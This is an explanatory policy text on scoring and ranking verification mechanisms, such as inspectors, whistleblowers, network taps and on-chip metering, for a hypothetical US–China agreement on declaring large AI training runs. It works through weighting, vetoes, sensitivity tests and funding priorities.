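The analyst first fixes the rule, the subgoal, the adversary and the deadline, since changing any of them can change the scores. In the example below, the United States wants to check that China declares every training run above 10²⁶ operations. The subgoal is to account for the use of known data centres, the adversary is a Chinese government that helps an operator hide a run, and the deadline is the start of the agreement in one year. It also helps to choose weights and minimum scores before anyone sees the results, because analysts may otherwise be tempted to adjust the weights and minimums until the mechanism they prefer ranks first.

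Baker and colleagues next compiled a list of candidate mechanisms. They collected proposals for verifying AI rules, methods from other verification regimes, and tools designed for related purposes such as enforcement. They also looked for mechanisms that would exploit a known "fingerprint" or resource requirement of AI work. Finally, they added variants that would fix a weakness or serve a different subgoal. Without these variants, an analyst could reject an idea that needed only a small change.

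### Matching evidence to criteria

Each criterion needs evidence that can actually inform it. The table applies this to the six properties that Baker's team at RAND assesses.

| Criterion | Evidence to rely on | Evidence to discount |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | Attacks by an independent team; calculations of what a given number of checks would find | Accuracy when operators cooperate |
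| False alarm rate | Long recordings of honest work at many sites | Short tests, or tests on idle chips |
| Confidentiality | Measurements of what the collected data reveal | The designer's account of what the device is meant to collect |
| Security | Attacks by the Prover's own specialists; scans of finished devices | Commercial certificates that assume weaker attackers |
| Setup speed | Past development times; experts' ranges for a specified device | How often papers mention the idea |
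| Cost | Calculations for a stated number of chips | The price of one prototype |

Political acceptance needs its own entry, based mainly on precedents and on what officials in both countries say. A laboratory result should change that entry only if it answers an objection a government has raised.

Every score should be a range with a best guess inside it. If there is no suitable evidence, the range should be very wide. Entering 5 out of 10 instead would rate the mechanism as average when nobody knows how it performs.

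When sources conflict, the analyst should check whether they are assessing the same mechanism. Scher and Thiergart consider limiting communication between chips promising. A data centre would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128. Chips would exchange data quickly within their group but slowly with anything outside it. The slow connection could carry a model's text replies, but not the updates that chips share in a large training run. Ansari rates networking restrictions much lower, calling them speculative if chips have to enforce them. But Ansari calls external limits on cluster size near-term, and Scher and Thiergart's version is also external because it uses networking equipment. The two sources therefore mostly agree about readiness.

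They differ more about how long the limits would remain useful. Ansari cites a warning that the limits' value is increasingly doubtful because new training methods need much less communication. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one project synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes. Scher and Thiergart also acknowledge that changes in AI development could defeat the limits. An analyst could record this as a fairly high readiness score and a wide range for detection, because averaging the two verdicts would hide the reason for the uncertainty.

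Analysts also need to check whether sources that agree are independent. On compute accounting, Scher and Thiergart cite forthcoming work by Baker and colleagues, apparently the report that RAND published in 2025. That report cites Scher and Thiergart on workload classification and thanks them for feedback or discussion. If an analyst counts each publication separately, some judgements will count twice. The analyst can prevent this by recording where each claim originated, whether in an experiment, a calculation or one person's estimate, and counting each origin once. For example, the estimate that on-chip mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development is one piece of evidence, however many reviews repeat it.

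### Four mechanisms for one subgoal

The example compares four mechanisms on three criteria, using invented scores out of 10. Assurance is ten times the probability that a mechanism, once in place, would expose an undeclared run before it finished. Readiness is ten times the probability that the mechanism would be in place by the deadline. Confidentiality measures how well the mechanism would protect the Prover's secrets, with 10 meaning that the Verifier learns only whether the data centre complies.

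| Mechanism | Assurance | Confidentiality | Readiness within one year | Total, equal weights | Total, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 5 | 5 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Whistleblowers | 4 | 7 | 9 | **6.7** | 5.6 |
| Network taps | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| On-chip metering | 8 | 8 | 1 | 5.7 | **6.6** |

The totals are weighted sums. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are a mechanism's three scores and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1, the total is

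V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.

With equal weights, whistleblowers rank first. An analyst who cares most about catching violations might instead give assurance a weight of 0.6 and the other criteria 0.2 each, which ranks on-chip metering first. Metering ranks first because its other scores make up for there being only a 10% chance that it would be in place for the Verifier to use when the agreement started.

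A veto threshold corrects this. If a mechanism must have a readiness of at least 5, meaning an even chance of being available, metering and taps both drop out and inspectors beat whistleblowers by 5.8 to 5.6. A threshold of 3 would exclude only metering and put taps first with 6.4. Because the threshold decides which of the remaining mechanisms wins, the analyst has to justify it by considering what would happen if the agreement began and the chosen mechanism was not available.

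Suppose that a five-year deadline raises readiness to 8 for taps and 5 for metering, and leaves it at 9 for the other two. Under equal weights, taps now come first with 7.3, followed by metering with 7.0, whistleblowers with 6.7 and inspectors with 6.3. The mechanisms are no better at catching cheats than before, but the negotiators have time to wait for the better ones.

### Sums, dominance and vetoes

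Adding scores is valid only under certain conditions, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) sets out. The main condition is that the trade-off people would make between any two criteria must not depend on the level of the others. Readiness violates this condition because a government might give up some confidentiality for a better chance of detection if the mechanism will exist, but it has no reason to give up anything if the mechanism won't exist.

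Multiplying assurance by readiness avoids the problem, because the product is the chance that a mechanism is in place and detects the run. Within one year, that chance is 45% for inspectors, 36% for whistleblowers, 28% for taps and 8% for metering. Within five years, taps have the highest chance, at 56%, while metering reaches only 40%. Confidentiality could remain a separate criterion, with its own minimum.

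Weights also mean little without the scales they apply to. Analysts often stretch each criterion so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 10. Doing this to the one-year scores and weighting the criteria equally gives 6.7 for metering, 6.0 for taps, 5.6 for whistleblowers and 4.2 for inspectors. Metering moves from last to first, although no judgement about any mechanism has changed. Stretching the scales made the difference between 5 and 8 for confidentiality count as much as the difference between 1 and 9 for readiness.

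Decision analysts set the weights by asking people to compare specific improvements, a technique called swing weighting. For example, they might ask negotiators whether they would rather raise the chance of detection from 40% to 80% or the chance of readiness from 10% to 90%, and how much more they value the one they prefer. Asking only whether detection is more important than readiness would not be enough, because the answer depends on how much each would change.

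Analysts can test for dominance without choosing weights. One mechanism dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A dominated mechanism cannot come first under any sensible set of weights. In the example, no mechanism dominates another at either deadline, so the test eliminates none of them. If the deadline were distant enough for taps to reach a readiness of 9, taps would dominate both inspectors and whistleblowers.

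Vetoes can also be applied when mechanisms are compared in pairs, as in some of the ELECTRE methods, which Bernard Roy began developing in France in the 1960s. In the versions with vetoes, one option outranks another only if enough of the weighted criteria support it and it is not much worse on any single criterion. If the limit were a gap of 5 points, metering could not outrank inspectors or whistleblowers, which lead it by 8 points on readiness, but it could still outrank taps, which lead it by 3. These methods sometimes leave two options unranked against each other, which may be the best description of the evidence.

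Fist and colleagues use the simpler kind of veto for AI policy in general. They want every intervention to meet five criteria. For example, it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries, or create a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse. They identify 23 policies that pass. This screen guards against unacceptable side effects, but someone with a limited budget still has to choose among the 23.

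For verification mechanisms, it makes sense to apply the vetoes first, then remove dominated options, and use weights only to rank whatever is left. This order limits the damage that badly chosen weights can do. A score given as a range can fall on both sides of a veto threshold. If the readiness of taps is between 2 and 6 and the threshold is 5, for example, they have neither passed nor failed, and the analyst should report the ranking both with and without them.

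### How easily the order changes

The first sensitivity test varies the weights. Let w be the weight on assurance, and split the rest equally between confidentiality and readiness. At the one-year deadline without a veto, whistleblowers rank first when w is below about 0.45, taps when it is between 0.45 and 0.5, and metering when it is above 0.5. Few people could say whether assurance deserves a weight of 0.44 or 0.51, yet that difference changes the recommendation from whistleblowers to metering. At the five-year deadline, whistleblowers rank first only when w is below about 0.14, taps when it is between 0.14 and 0.5, and metering when it is above 0.5.

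The scores may also be wrong. Suppose each of the twelve one-year scores is equally likely to be correct, one point too high or one point too low, independently of the others. Under equal weights, whistleblowers would then rank first outright only 51% of the time. Inspectors would do so 19% of the time, taps 6% and metering 1%, and the rest would be ties for first. A report that ranked whistleblowers first without these figures would overstate how strongly the scores favor them.

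Disagreement between raters can affect the order even more. The 7 for the assurance of taps might be the average of a 9 from half the panel and a 5 from the other half. Under equal weights, taps would tie with whistleblowers for first place with a 9 but come last with a 5. The analyst should therefore publish the individual scores, the ranking that follows from each, the raters' reasons, and any change that results from weighting experts by their past accuracy. If the low scorers had a particular attack in mind, readers can then check whether it works.

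### What a list of single mechanisms leaves out

Even a list that passes these tests has a serious defect, because it scores each mechanism as if it were the only one. Whistleblowers, for example, are scored as having a 40% chance of exposing an undeclared run. Assuming the mechanisms fail independently, adding whistleblowers to taps that have a 70% chance raises the chance of detection from 70% to 82%. If metering is also in place, adding whistleblowers raises it from 94% to 96.4%. The value of a whistleblower programme thus depends on what else the Verifier has, so a single score cannot capture it.

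The list treats inspectors and taps as alternatives for first place, although taps might not be trustworthy without inspectors. Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to check random samples of the tamper-evident enclosures around monitoring devices.

The RAND team avoided ranking mechanisms. It included a mechanism in its overview if the mechanism could at least plausibly satisfy all the criteria, such as robustness, confidentiality and cost, while completing at least one subgoal. It also included mechanisms that would probably strengthen one that met this condition. Every included mechanism had to differ meaningfully from the others in its trade-offs or assumptions.

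The second condition protects mechanisms that would score badly alone. Satellite images cannot rule out hidden data centres, since a Prover might build one under water. But Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have experience of building underwater data centres, so hiring one would expose the project to whistleblowers in that company and intelligence agencies monitoring it. The threat of detection by satellite would therefore push the Prover into a riskier plan. Baker and colleagues list 15 such supplementary mechanisms, which seem either too limited in scope to complete a subgoal or clearly possible to circumvent.

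This rule is good for choosing what to study further but less useful for choosing what to buy, because "plausibly" is a low standard and more than twenty mechanisms meet at least one of the two conditions.

The team then arranged the more robust mechanisms into its six verification layers, each covering all four subgoals. The table shows what each layer would contribute to the subgoal in the example.

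| Layer | How it would help account for the use of known data centres | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Chips sign records of what they run | The clearest view of the computation | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Vetted devices compare traffic between chips with declared work | Engineers could fit them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
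| Analog sensors | Power and other readings show whether declared work explains the chips' activity | Engineers could fit them to existing chips | Limited precision; the analysis probably needs separate trusted chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report undeclared work | Little preparation | Effectiveness depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Questioners look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
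| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence by their own means | May work without the Prover's cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

A layer combines several mechanisms. Power sensors cannot confirm that a declared training run happened as described, so their layer also includes re-running parts of the work on trusted chips. It also includes tracing chips from the factory onwards to deal with hidden data centres. Each of these parts has its own difficulties, so an analyst who scored only the sensors would overrate the layer's feasibility.

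Layers can also protect each other. To sabotage a chip's security features, a state would need people to find a flaw, tamper with the chips or alter the design at the factory. One person with experience in hardware manufacturing told the RAND researchers that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several levels of approval. A whistleblower programme might therefore expose such a change as well as the forbidden training run. If so, treating the two checks as independent would understate their combined detection rate, just as ignoring a shared weakness would overstate it.

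### Different settings, different winners

Another objection to a single ranking is that the best mechanism depends on who is checking whom. Ansari judged how well twenty hardware mechanisms fit four policy settings, taking into account each mechanism's technical maturity, the likely adversary and what institutions in each setting could require.

| Setting | Mechanisms that Ansari considers best suited to it |
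|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Cloud companies' own records; identity checks on customers; workload classification; trusted execution environments; licences for large training runs |
| Agreement between two states | Chip location tracking; remote attestation; remote disablement; export controls; controls on chipmaking equipment and factories |
| Multilateral treaty | On-chip metering; cryptographic proof of training; FlexHEG devices; physical inspection; hardware off-switches; controls on chipmaking equipment and factories |
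| Industry self-regulation | Cloud companies' own records; trusted execution environments; internal licensing rules; limits on customers' access |

Cloud companies' billing records work well for a domestic regulator, which can compel the companies to disclose them. They would be much less useful to the United States if the Chinese government could dictate their contents.

The running case is an agreement between two states, but the second row suits it only partly. Export controls and remote disablement let one country restrict another, whereas the running case requires each state to show the other that it is complying. Ansari describes the existing US export controls as a unilateral version of this setting. Physical inspection appears among the best mechanisms only in the treaty row, although it was central to the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow. The treaty row is probably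 the better starting point for a reciprocal agreement between the United States and China. Ansari acknowledges that the matching also leaves out which governments and companies would support or oppose each mechanism.

### Replacing technology with access

Scher and Thiergart's claim that access can often replace missing technology is easiest to defend for locating chips. Inspectors could count a random sample of the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed, without waiting for chips that can securely report their own location.

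Communication limits show how access could help with the subgoal in the example. Engineers would set them up with networking equipment and minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors and cameras would check that nobody added faster connections. The Verifier would not need new AI chips or have to see the Prover's code. However, the limits might be strict enough to stop a data centre from serving models that handle images or video.

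Access works less well when the Verifier needs to know what a chip has calculated. An inspector can see that a chip is in its rack, but not what program it is running. Re-running declared work would reveal that, but it requires computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A mechanism that relies on access instead of technology is ready sooner, but it usually protects confidential information somewhat less well and is somewhat less acceptable politically.

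Governments can reduce that loss by planning where they put their chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating the chips in fewer places and building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations and from data centres that do other work. Inspectors would then see less that is unrelated to the agreement. If this raised inspectors' confidentiality score from 5 to 7, their total in the one-year example would rise to 7.0 under equal weights, and they would rank first without any improvement in verification technology.

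### Ranking combinations

Given these objections, it may be better to compare combinations of mechanisms than single ones. The next table compares every pair in the example, under the assumptions that the two mechanisms fail independently and that the pair protects secrets as well as its less confidential member does. The second assumption is optimistic, since a Verifier might learn more by combining the two sets of data.

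| Pair | Chance of detection | Confidentiality | Chance that both are ready in one year | Chance that both are ready in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and whistleblowers | 70% | 5 | 81% | 81% |
| Inspectors and taps | 85% | 5 | 36% | 72% |
| Whistleblowers and taps | 82% | 7 | 36% | 72% |
| Inspectors and metering | 90% | 5 | 9% | 45% |
| Whistleblowers and metering | 88% | 7 | 9% | 45% |
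| Taps and metering | 94% | 7 | 4% | 40% |

Suppose the United States requires at least an 80% chance of detection and at least a 50% chance that both mechanisms will be ready. No pair meets both requirements within one year. Within five years, taps paired with either inspectors or whistleblowers meet both. The pair with whistleblowers looks better, unless the United States thinks a chance of detection three percentage points higher is worth the extra intrusion of inspectors.

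Taps and metering ranked first and second as single mechanisms at the five-year deadline, but together they fail the readiness requirement. The pair that the United States would probably choose includes whistleblowers, who ranked third. The United States could also combine inspectors, whistleblowers and taps, which would raise the chance of detection to 91% but lower confidentiality to 5.

Requiring every mechanism in a combination to be ready is strict, because if one of a pair is late, the Verifier can still use the other. A regime could therefore begin with inspectors and whistleblowers and add taps when they become available. It is then more useful to rank sequences of mechanisms, specifying what the Verifier would have after one year and after five in each. A full comparison would repeat this for all four subgoals, since the weakest one limits the whole regime.

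### What to deploy first and what to fund first

A government that needs verification next year should deploy mechanisms that will be ready by then. A funder should look for the mechanism where money would help most, which may be one that nobody can use yet. In the example, inspectors and whistleblowers together have a 70% chance of catching an undeclared run. Taps would raise this to 91%, and metering would raise it to 94%.

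A hypothetical grant could raise the chance that taps will be ready within five years from 80% to 90%, or raise the chance for metering from 50% to 70%. Allowing for the chance that the other device is also ready, funding taps would add about 1.3 percentage points to the expected chance of detection, and funding metering would add about 2.1. Metering would therefore be the better choice for the grant, even though it is the last device the government could deploy. Taps would be the better choice if the grant raised the chance for metering by only 10 points.

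Few funders have figures like these, but published research priorities give some guidance. Scher and Thiergart say work must start early on several things, including FlexHEG devices, data centres that both sides trust, and chips that can run models but not train them. Ansari also prioritises FlexHEG devices, along with on-chip metering, proof of training and hardware-enforced licences. Trusted computers could be an especially good investment because several mechanisms need them, though a ranking of mechanisms might omit them. Baker and his co-authors, for example, would use small clusters of them to re-run declared work and analyse sensor readings.

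Baker and colleagues suggest funding initial development and pilot programmes first, then attacks by world-class red teams, and only then manufacturing. This order would avoid wasting the best attackers' limited time on designs that do not work. Grants for this kind of work have been small so far. The RAND report lists $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced by a funder in 2025, for hardware-enabled mechanisms.

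On-chip mechanisms have an additional deadline, because governments can require new features in AI chips fairly easily only while few companies manufacture them. Ansari thinks this could become harder by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. If development began in April 2026, when the review appeared, and took 18 months to four years, and deployment took another four years, enough chips would have the features sometime between late 2031 and 2034. A two-year delay would move that to between late 2033 and 2036, after the pessimistic date and close to the optimistic one. Network taps are less affected, since some versions would work with chips already in use.

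Ansari advises governments to fund immature mechanisms but not to pass laws that assume those mechanisms already exist, because unenforceable rules would damage a regulator's credibility. Governments could start now on common standards for chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers and hardware security specifications. A registry would help inspectors immediately, and on-chip mechanisms would need one later.
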